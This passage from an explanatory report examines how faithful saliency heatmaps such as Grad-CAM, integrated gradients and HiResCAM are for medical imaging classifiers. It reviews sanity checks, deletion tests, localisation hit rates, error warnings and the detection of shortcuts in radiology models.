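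Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's layers were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation did not, even when every layer was random. Guided backpropagation calculates gradients for single pixels but sets negative values to zero at each layer as it works backward through the model. Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, also failed the test.

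With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several steps. Each pixel's difference from the baseline is part of its score, so the photograph remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless. The signs of the scores, however, became random almost immediately. The rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero when signs were included, although the maps still looked alike without them. A radiologist whose display ignores the signs might not notice that the model had changed.

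Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised the labels, getting more than 95% of them right, but did no better than chance on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, which would look sensible to anyone who did not know about the shuffling. The medical equivalent would be to assign diagnoses to CT scans at random and train a new model on them. If the heatmaps stayed the same, they could not have explained how the original model linked scans to diagnoses.

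An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures very similar to some of these heatmaps without using a model. On a radiograph it would trace the ribs, the heart and the border of any mass, so a radiologist looking for the mass would find it marked.

### What a pass or a fail proves

A heatmap that stays the same when the model changes is useless for finding faults in the model. But whether the heatmap changes can depend on the images. Many photographs contain one main object, and a trained network and a random one may both respond to it because there is little else to respond to. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a test on images that each contained a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and its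 maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed this time.

The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and gives 1 if they are identical. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two guided methods that failed. A developer who tries several measures and reports only one could therefore choose the result they prefer.

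Passing this test shows only that the heatmap depends on the model's weights in some way. Software that used the weights to generate a meaningless random pattern would also pass every time. Grad-CAM has passed the test, including on chest radiographs in Chapagai and colleagues' three-hospital study. These results rule out one serious fault, but they don't show that the colours mark the areas the model relied on.

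### Eight methods on chest radiographs

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran four tests on eight methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used two public image collections, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and the other with boxes around pneumonia. Besides methods already described, they tested a smoothed version of integrated gradients; SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image; and XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions.

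The localisation test measured how well each heatmap matched the outlines or boxes. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the expert's region, and recall is the share of the region that the heatmap marks. The test combined the two over all thresholds into a score with a maximum of 1. For comparison, Arun and colleagues trained networks specifically to locate the disease. They also averaged all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation images into a single map, which they used for every patient.

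XRAI scored highest of the eight methods, with 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia. The networks trained to locate the disease scored 0.404 and 0.596. The average map scored 0.142 and 0.465, which was as good as or better than the other seven methods, although it did not use the patient's own image.

A method passed the randomisation test if scrambling the model changed the method's maps at least as much as switching to another patient's image would. The repeatability test compared maps from two copies of the same network, trained from different random starts. The reproducibility test compared maps from two different types of network. To pass either of these two tests, a method needed an average SSIM above 0.5. The table lists the collections on which each method passed.

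| Method | Beats the average map | Changes when the model is scrambled | Similar for two trained copies | Similar for two types of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
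| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |

XRAI was the best at finding the disease but failed the randomisation test on both collections. Much of its maps' accuracy may come from the structure of the radiograph itself. The two guided methods passed, although they had failed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, which used different images and a different standard for passing.

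Even the same team got conflicting results. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), a shorter paper on the pneumonia collection, found that plain gradients and smoothed integrated gradients hardly changed under randomisation. Both methods passed in the longer paper, which used SSIM, while the shorter one measured rank correlation and overlap with the boxes. Grad-CAM passed in both papers.

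Only the randomisation test bears directly on faithfulness. A chest tube strongly suggests pneumothorax, but much of it may lie outside the outline, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. If a model used the tube, a faithful heatmap would do badly on localisation. Repeatability is also hard to interpret, because two copies of a network may reach the same accuracy by using different regions, in which case their heatmaps should differ. Repeatability still matters to a hospital, since a routine update could change the heatmaps without changing accuracy. For users who mainly want to know where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend a model trained to locate it.

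### Colour where the network cannot see

Grad-CAM can put its brightest colour on a region that had no effect on the score, because it averages the gradients over the whole feature map. Averaging did no harm in the small network of the previous section, where every cell in a feature map had the same gradient. Other networks give each cell its own weight in the final layer. Suppose such a network has one feature map and ignores the bottom half of it.

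| Cell | Feature map | Weight in the final layer | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The score is 3 × 1 + 6 × 0 = 3, which gives a probability of 95%, and the whole score comes from the top left cell. The gradient in each cell equals its weight, so Grad-CAM averages the four weights to get 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by that average. The brightest spot on the heatmap is then at the bottom right.

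Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max[ 0, Σ over *k* of (∂*y* / ∂*Aₖ*(*i*, *j*)) × *Aₖ*(*i*, *j*) ]

If a network ends in a single layer of this kind, each cell's value before clipping is exactly what the cell added to the score. If it ends in several such layers, neither method guarantees this. Standard ResNets and DenseNets, two families of network that are common in radiology, end by averaging, so the two methods give identical maps at the last convolutional layer.

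In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested the problem on a realistic network. They trained a version of VGG16, an older photograph classifier, with the weights for the lower part of its last feature maps fixed at zero, so it could not use the bottom 54 rows of a 224-row image (24% of the area). The right answer was still among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a version without this restriction. They then made 200 images with two animals of the same kind, one of them in the strip the network could not use.

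A faithful heatmap would leave the strip blank. To measure how much colour fell there, Taimeskhanov and colleagues divided the norm of the heatmap in the strip (the square root of its summed squares) by the norm of the whole map. An evenly coloured image would score 49%. Grad-CAM averaged about 22%, so it favoured the visible part but still coloured an animal that could not have affected the output. Score-CAM scored 19% to 20%, Eigen-CAM scored 52% to 56%, which is no better than even colouring, and HiResCAM scored zero.

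Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyze a simple network with random weights, more than 20 filters and half of its feature maps blocked. They prove that, on average, Grad-CAM gives a positive value wherever there is something in the image, whether or not the network can use it.

HiResCAM had a different fault in this experiment. It left the lowest 61% of the image blank, although only 24% was hidden. The cells just above the block respond to parts of the image well below them, but the heatmap shows each cell's colour at the cell's own position. Draelos and Carin's guarantee therefore applies to cells in the last layer, but not exactly to pixels.

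A heatmap that credits the wrong region could lead a radiologist to trust an unsound prediction or reject a sound one. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans in which a network had predicted lung abnormalities. For the same network and scans, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM map might reject a sound prediction.

In ordinary photographs, the less faithful map often looked more convincing. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps. For most types of object, the workers judged Grad-CAM's patches to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. HiResCAM provably shows what each cell contributed in these networks, but Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly more with the objects' true outlines (31.8% against 29.1% for one network), so choosing a method by overlap would have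 favored the less faithful one.

### Tiny changes and conflicting maps

Altering an image too slightly for people to see can change its heatmap without changing the predicted label, as Ghorbani and colleagues found in work described by Taimeskhanov and colleagues. The same paper also describes a study by Heo and colleagues, who instead trained the model further to make its Grad-CAM maps unreliable.

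This is possible because a function can be almost flat and still have steep gradients. Take a score *f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.01 × sin(1000*x*), where *x* is the brightness of one spot. The second term changes the score by at most 0.01. The gradient is 11 at *x* = 0 and −9 at *x* = 0.00314. Between these two points the score changes by only about 0.003, but the spot on a signed gradient map would change from strongly positive to strongly negative.

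The map in this example is faithful, because the gradient did reverse, but a doctor could learn nothing useful from it. The example is a worst case, as are Ghorbani and colleagues' images, which they altered on purpose. Ordinary scanner noise may change a map much less. A developer can test this by shifting each image by a few pixels, adding realistic noise and measuring how far the brightest spot moves.

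Different methods can also produce different heatmaps for the same image. Small differences are normal because the methods measure different things, but *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises investigating if, for example, one map marks a lung mass and another marks the edge of the image. It warns radiologists against choosing the map that fits their own reading, because that would only confirm what they already thought. It advises them to look at the validation data and ask the vendor instead.

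Agreement between two heatmaps is weaker evidence than it may seem, because related methods can be wrong in the same place. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both coloured the hidden strip in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' images. Both methods give each whole feature map a single weight, which causes the error.

### Removing the marked regions

If a heatmap has found the regions the model relied on, hiding them should lower the model's probability quickly. A deletion test hides the image piece by piece, starting with the piece with the highest heatmap value, and records the probability after each step. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, and a lower score is better. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the pieces in the same order, so a higher score is better.

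Here is a deletion test of two heatmaps for the same image:

| Share of image hidden | Probability, heatmap A | Probability, heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 25% | 40% | 80% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| **Deletion score** | **0.30** | **0.55** |

Heatmap A is better at ranking the regions by their effect on this model. Unlike a comparison with an expert's outline, the test would also give a higher score to a heatmap for marking a chest tube that the model relied on.

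As with occlusion, though, the probability may fall because the altered image is unfamiliar to the network, so the result depends on what fills the gaps. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much this matters for a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They compared seven heatmap methods on 116 test scans and hid patches in four ways. Three filled the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, removed the patch from the network's calculation without replacing it.

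These are the deletion scores for three of the methods and a random order. Gradient Attention Rollout, a method for transformers, combines gradients with attention weights from all layers.

| Method | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
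| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

With black patches, every method scored close to a random order, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all three methods were clearly better than random. A developer who used only black patches might wrongly conclude that none of the heatmaps worked. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the black-patch results to the patches being much darker than anything in the test scans.

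The top-scoring method also changed, from Gradient Attention Rollout with black patches to Grad-CAM with white ones, and the two tied with attention masking. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, and the two methods took the top two places throughout. Draelos and Carin's proof doesn't cover transformers, so HiResCAM's poor result does not contradict it.

A reader could not have predicted the scores by looking at the maps. In a malignant example, every method designed to explain a single class marked the lesion, but their scores differed widely. The two leading methods scored about the same but produced noticeably different maps for scans without a lesion. The study is limited to one task and one model, which was right only 57% of the time. Attention masking works only for transformers.

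For other networks, developers can retrain the model on images with the high-scoring regions removed, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar. Poolpol and colleagues cite a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that did this and found that several methods performed about as well as a random ranking. But the retrained model may learn to use regions that the original ignored, in which case its accuracy may stay high even though the heatmap correctly showed what the original relied on.

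Deletion, like occlusion, also works poorly when the evidence appears twice, such as fluid on both sides of the chest. A heatmap that correctly ranks one side first gets no credit until the other side is deleted too.

### More colour on the tumour

Developers can train a model to produce tidier heatmaps, which may look like progress towards faithfulness. Akter and colleagues examined one such technique on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of brain tumour. The technique adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model when flipping or cropping an image flips or crops its Grad-CAM heatmap in the same way. The training doesn't use the tumours' outlines.

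They compared a network trained in this way with an ordinary one. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the heatmap's peak falls inside the region experts marked. For the last measure in the table, the software removes whole patches of similar pixels instead of single pixels.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (higher is better) | 27.24% | 36.02% |
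| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour (higher is better) | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Patch removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps moved towards the tumours, but of the three removal tests, insertion improved, deletion got worse and the other was tied. For meningiomas, one of the three tumour types, insertion instead got worse (from 0.96 to 0.90) and deletion improved (from 0.69 to 0.41). The overall changes in insertion and deletion were smaller than the typical variation between the five groups of patients, so they may be due to chance.

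Deletion scores are also hard to compare between two networks, because they depend on how well each network handles missing pieces as well as on the quality of its heatmap, and training may have changed both. A fairer comparison would include each network's score when the pieces are deleted in random order.

In this collection, a low hit rate may even reflect accurate heatmaps. Akter and colleagues note earlier work showing that a model can predict the tumour type from information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain someone chose. For pituitary tumours, the ordinary network was right about 95% of the time, but only 7% of its heatmaps peaked inside the tumour. Either the heatmaps were wrong or the network was using something other than the tumour, and the hit rate doesn't show which.

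### How often researchers check

Few studies that show heatmaps report any of these tests. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a systematic review of 490 radiology studies published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 (37%) used some form of explanation, and only one formally measured its quality.

More recent figures are only a little better. Fotopoulos (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024, all of which used explanations. In 193 of them the researchers had validated the explanations in some way, but only 10 relied on quantitative measures. More than half of the 193 relied on the opinions of experts or users, who can judge only how plausible a heatmap is. (Another 74 used a mixture of approaches, which may include some measurements.)

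### What a developer would have to show

"Our heatmaps are faithful" is too vague to test. A developer could instead claim that, for pneumothorax in the current version of the model, hiding the brightest tenth of the heatmap lowers the model's score more than hiding a random region of the same size. The developer should also report the share of patients for whom this is true. The impossibility theorems described earlier show that such effects can't, in general, be inferred from the values a method like integrated gradients assigns, so the developer has to run the model on the altered images.

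The random regions should have similar shapes and lie within the body, because a heatmap would too easily beat regions of empty background. The developer should also repeat the test with at least two ways of filling the gaps. If the heatmap beats random regions with one filling but not another, the claim is not yet established. An average map, like the one Arun and colleagues used, is a useful second comparison. If it predicts the drop in score as well as the patient's own heatmap does, the heatmap adds nothing about the individual patient.

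A removal test can't show whether a heatmap colours areas that the network ignores. To check this, the developer needs a test case where those areas are known. Taimeskhanov and colleagues hope that their blocked network will become a standard check, and a developer could train a blocked copy of a radiology model. If the model ends in one layer with a separate weight for each cell, the developer can use HiResCAM and cite the proof, noting that the proof applies to cells, not pixels.

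The developer would also have to choose a similarity measure and a pass mark before scrambling the model's weights, and report how much the heatmaps change under realistic noise and after retraining. None of these tests has an agreed pass mark, so a hospital needs the numbers, not just the word "passed". Agreement with radiologists' outlines should be reported separately because it doesn't test what the model relied on. Where the measures conflict, Akter and colleagues want researchers to report the conflict instead of settling on one favourable conclusion.

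## Can a heatmap warn of a wrong prediction or a shortcut?

People who recommend heatmaps to hospitals say they can improve safety in two ways. A radiologist might reject a wrong prediction after seeing that the heatmap highlights an odd part of the scan, and a developer might discover that the model has learned a shortcut after seeing heatmaps repeatedly highlight a hospital's marker on the scans. Both uses require the heatmap to look different when something is wrong, and someone to notice the difference.

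### Does the colour fall on the disease?

Highlighting in an unexpected part of an image is a poor warning of a wrong prediction if it also appears with many correct ones. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding on chest radiographs from Stanford. A separate group outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The researchers scored the heatmaps and the second group's markings against the first two radiologists' outlines, using only radiographs on which the model had correctly detected the finding.

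Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 65.9%. The researchers also measured overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Grad-CAM's overlap was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists', although it was higher on two findings. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

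An accurate model can still produce heatmaps that highlight the wrong place. One model detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but its Grad-CAM peak fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

Results for mammograms are similar. Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, collected mammograms from 1,496 women with breast cancer and 1,496 without, and kept a quarter of the women for testing. Three radiologists drew boxes around the cancers, and a heatmap peak within 15 pixels of a box counted as a hit. The hit rates were 0.41 for Grad-CAM, 0.30 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.35 for Eigen-CAM, which colours the dominant pattern in the last feature maps. The rates hardly changed when the researchers counted only cancers that the model had detected (0.41, 0.31 and 0.36). A radiologist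 who dismissed every detection whose Grad-CAM peak missed the cancer would dismiss about 59% of the correct detections.

Some patients may get worse heatmaps than others. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) examined 1,345 mammogram views with cancer. The peaks of Grad-CAM heatmaps hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour, and 58% of those in other breasts. About half of this gap came from differences between the cases, mainly because cancers in dense breasts were more often clusters of calcium specks, which every tested method located less well. The remaining gap of 7.6 hits per 100 cancers was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

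When a heatmap misses a lesion, either the heatmap is wrong about what the model used or the model didn't use the lesion. Saporta and colleagues point out that the hit rate is the same in both cases. Jaheen tried to separate them by filling in each lesion with the surrounding tissue and comparing the drop in the model's score with the drop after filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere. The models relied less on the lesion in dense breasts. The heatmaps also did well on a removal test in at least 94% of views. Some of the heatmaps that missed the lesion may therefore have correctly shown that the model used other tissue.

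### Wrong predictions at three hospital sites

A radiologist needs to know whether the prediction on the screen is wrong, and a low average hit rate can't show that. Chapagai and colleagues directly tested whether a heatmap can warn of a wrong prediction. They trained their convolutional network and vision transformer on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both models on other NIH patients, patients at Stanford, and patients at two hospitals in Hanoi, which they treated as one site. With up to 12 findings per radiograph, each model made 303,768 decisions.

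Between 47% and 66% of positive predictions were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so there were many errors to catch. The models also missed disease. At NIH the convolutional network detected 42.4% of patients with oedema (fluid in the lungs), but at Stanford it detected only 0.8%. It still generally scored Stanford patients with oedema higher than those without it (AUROC 0.83), but the threshold chosen at NIH was too high for Stanford.

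On 520 findings at Stanford, the radiologists' hit rate was 0.888, compared with 0.575 for Grad-CAM on the convolutional network and 0.381 on the transformer. On a larger set of findings in Hanoi, Grad-CAM's hit rates on the two models were only 0.327 and 0.224. Hit rates also varied widely between findings. For the convolutional network, the heatmap's peak nearly always fell on an enlarged heart at NIH (0.964) but rarely on thickened lung lining in Hanoi (0.053).

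Hospitals have no expert outlines for new patients, so Chapagai and colleagues needed a warning sign that worked without them. They used the measure described earlier of how concentrated each heatmap was on the chest. They then calculated an AUROC for how well it separated correct positive predictions from wrong ones. For comparison, they did the same with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold. Guessing would give 0.5. These are the results for the convolutional network:

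| Site | Heatmap concentration | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence was modestly useful at all three sites, while the heatmap was useful only in Hanoi, and less so than confidence. For the transformer, the heatmap figures were between 0.522 and 0.536 at every site.

Wrong predictions rarely came with strange heatmaps. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's positive predictions had a heatmap less concentrated on the chest than an evenly coloured image, although about half or more of those predictions were wrong. A confident false alarm comes from what looks like strong evidence of a disease, and this evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does when the disease is real.

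### A warning sign that reversed

A weak sign of error can still be useful if it adds information to a stronger one. Chapagai and colleagues therefore built an error detector from the model's confidence and how closely its predictions for a radiograph and its mirror image agreed. They fitted the detector on NIH patients, with and without heatmap concentration as an additional input.

Adding the heatmap hardly improved the detector's AUROC. For the convolutional network's positive predictions, it changed by +0.002 at NIH, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. For the transformer, the largest change was +0.005. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the results rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

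The detector got worse in Hanoi because the relation between heatmap and error reversed. At NIH, among predictions with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to associate concentration with error. In Hanoi, such predictions were less often wrong. LIME and SHAP heatmaps of the same network showed a similar shift, so it is not due to Grad-CAM alone.

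The mix of findings probably explains why a concentrated heatmap can seem to indicate a correct prediction at one hospital and a mistake at another. Suppose heatmaps for an enlarged heart are always concentrated and those for thickened lung lining never are. At a hospital where most enlarged-heart predictions are right and most lung-lining predictions are wrong, concentration will seem to indicate a correct prediction. If the next hospital has the opposite error rates, concentration will seem to indicate a mistake, even though the heatmaps are no different. When Chapagai and colleagues looked within single findings, concentration was close to useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones at both NIH and Hanoi.

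The difference matters if a hospital wants to act only on the more reliable half of the predictions. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive predictions were wrong. Keeping the most confident half lowered that share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps lowered it only to 50.3%. At NIH, the same heatmap selection raised the share slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

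Heatmaps were more useful for finding missed disease, but only after the researchers refitted the detector with labelled cases from the new hospital. At Stanford, this raised the detector's AUROC by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. Chapagai and colleagues would rather use the labelled cases to reset the models' thresholds.

The study used a single summary of each heatmap, and no radiologists took part. A radiologist might object to a patch over healthy lung that would pass the concentration measure. But hit rates are low, so the radiologist would also see misplaced patches on many correct predictions. Saporta and colleagues found that heatmaps overlapped more with the disease when the model was more confident (a rank correlation of 0.285), and suggested that heatmaps may be safer to use with confident positive predictions. A hospital that follows this advice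 is using confidence as the warning, and the software can display confidence without a heatmap.

### How three shortcuts came to light

Heatmaps have a better record of revealing shortcuts than wrong predictions, because a developer can look for a pattern across many patients. But their role varied considerably among the best-known medical cases.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the radiographs from Mount Sinai in New York had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of those from NIH. A model that recognised the hospital and ignored the lungs could therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.86 on the two collections combined. Pneumonia models often did worse at hospitals they had not trained on, and a separate network could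 identify the hospital almost perfectly. Heatmaps for that network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but other parts of the image also indicated the hospital. The heatmaps helped to identify one cue, but the outside tests and the difference in pneumonia rates revealed the risk of a shortcut.

Heatmaps were more useful in a study of COVID-19 models. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined models trained on X-rays of infected patients from some sources and uninfected patients from others. The models did much worse on X-rays from new sources. Heatmaps often highlighted the image borders and the letters that label the left or right side of the body, so the researchers could alter the images to test whether the models relied on these features.

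Researchers found the chest-drain shortcut without using heatmaps. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube to drain the air, so many radiographs labelled as pneumothorax show patients who already have a drain. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, and colleagues labelled the drains in a public collection of radiographs and tested a model separately on patients with and without one. In their 2020 study, the model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model therefore performed worse on untreated patients, who needed it most.

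### Why heatmaps miss other shortcuts

Some cues have no particular location. A scanner can leave its own pattern of contrast, sharpness and noise across the whole image. If a model recognises the scanner from the texture of the lungs, the heatmap will mark the lungs, and a radiologist will probably approve. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. A heatmap that marked the hip would look sensible, but a developer could discover the problem by comparing the model's predictions for patients with and without fractures who were scanned on the same machine.

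Other cues overlap the disease on the image. Part of a chest drain may lie in the same air space as the pneumothorax, and a Grad-CAM cell can cover 5 cm of the patient, so a single bright patch may contain both. One disease can also be a cue for another. If patients with fluid around the lungs often have pneumonia too, a model may raise its pneumonia score when it detects the fluid. The heatmap would then mark the lower lung, where pneumonia is common.

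A cue may also be rare or unexpected. If it appears in 2% of images and a developer looks at 50 random heatmaps, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of those images contains it. Even when one does, the developer has to recognise that the highlighted feature is not part of the disease. That is easy if the cue is a hospital's marker but much harder if it is a slight difference in how patients hold their shoulders.

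### Experiments with planted cues

Adebayo and colleagues deliberately built faulty models so that they would know what a good explanation should show. In one experiment, they trained networks to classify hand radiographs by bone maturity, and added a hospital tag reading "MGH" to the training images of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag. They repeated the experiments with knee radiographs and photographs of dogs.

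To check that a network relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if it then put more than 85% of those images in the class associated with the cue. For networks they counted as sound, the figure was below 10%.

They then tested four pixel-based methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared the maps using SSIM. By their rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean a weak resemblance and 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one. These are the results for the hand radiographs and the tag:

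| Comparison | First three methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, image with tag, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound networks, image without tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Sound network, image with tag, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that a developer who suspects the tag can find it by making heatmaps of tagged images. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

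The second row is for a developer who suspects nothing and looks at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give this developer no warning. With guided backpropagation, the faulty network's maps look much like the sound network's. The other methods' maps did differ between the two networks, but two sound copies of a network can also produce different maps, and a difference on an image without a tag can't show that the tag is the cause. A developer who has only the faulty network would also have nothing to compare it with.

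The third row shows false alarms. The maps often marked the tag even though the sound network did not rely on it. Guided backpropagation was best at finding a real fault but also gave the most false alarms, perhaps because it responds to sharp edges in any image. A developer who trusted a false alarm could reject a sound model.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, and others saw the training images that most influenced the prediction. A third group saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a prediction depends on a feature a person defined in advance, such as stripes. The researchers warned half the participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

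| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Heatmaps made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but the median rating was still neutral. Only people who saw concept scores and had received a warning tended to reject it. The participants were judging dog photographs, so radiologists might do better with radiographs because they know what belongs in the image.

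*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues against such a general conclusion. It proposes a common measure for different kinds of explanation and concludes that some may reveal unknown shortcuts. But a developer examining a single suspect model might not notice a difference that researchers can measure between models they built themselves.

### Adding a disease to a radiograph

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can change that cue and run the model again. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) present software that adds a disease to a real chest radiograph from a text instruction, such as "right upper lobe mass". They applied it to radiographs with no reported disease, then ran four existing models on the original and edited images.

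If a model uses only the signs of each disease, adding fluid around the lungs should not raise its score for a hernia. In all four models, adding one disease changed the scores for all the others tested. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the score for every other finding. Many of these cues overlap the disease in the image, so a heatmap could easily have failed to reveal them.

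The result depends on how well each edit produces the requested disease without changing anything else. A radiologist and a radiology trainee each examined 400 edited images. They judged 93% to be realistic and, for the six diseases used in the tests, found the requested disease in 89% to 99%. But they also found an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to show oedema, and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show other diseases. A higher score for an enlarged heart in such an image may therefore be correct. The readers saw no unedited radiographs for comparison, and the edits may include changes too subtle for people to see.

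Edited images can also help repair a model. Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on real radiographs and edited versions of them. Its AUROC was higher than that of a similar model trained only on real images, by 3% to 19% in internal tests and by 1% to 11% for five of the six diseases in external tests. Most of the shortcuts disappeared, but the new model tended to underestimate one disease when another was present. Each edited image had only one added disease, so the model had apparently learned that diseases rarely occur together.

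### Summarising thousands of heatmaps

Software can look for patterns in more heatmaps than a person could examine. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, introduce segment attribution tables. A separate model divides each image into named parts, such as eyes, mane and watermark. For each part, the software calculates

average influence = sum of heatmap values in the part / number of pixels in the part

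It ignores the sign of the result and combines the results for parts with the same name across all images. A watermark can therefore rank high even if it is small and appears in different corners of different images.

To test the method, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras and added a watermark to some of the zebra photographs. The table clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebra photographs had one. Accuracy on images with and without watermarks stayed about the same until the share passed 25%, so an accuracy test would have found the shortcut later. But the test used a known cue, because the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of parts and every image in the test set for the tables had one. A medical version would need software that recognises drains, markers, pacemakers and anything else that might be a shortcut.

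Grouping similar heatmaps doesn't require such a list. Hinns and Martens describe how Lapuschkin and colleagues used this approach to expose a model's reliance on a watermark, which appeared in about 20% of the horse photographs in a public collection. However, if a cue appears in different places in different images, software that groups heatmaps by where the colour falls may split the heatmaps that show it into several small groups, which are easier to overlook.

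*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method designed for cues that people cannot see. To find out whether a model that detects fluid around the lungs also uses signs of the patient's sex, a developer needs three models: the one being tested, one trained to predict sex, and one trained to detect fluid in a group where sex and fluid are unrelated. For each model, the software divides each image into regions, ranks them by average heatmap value, and takes each region's median rank across all test images.

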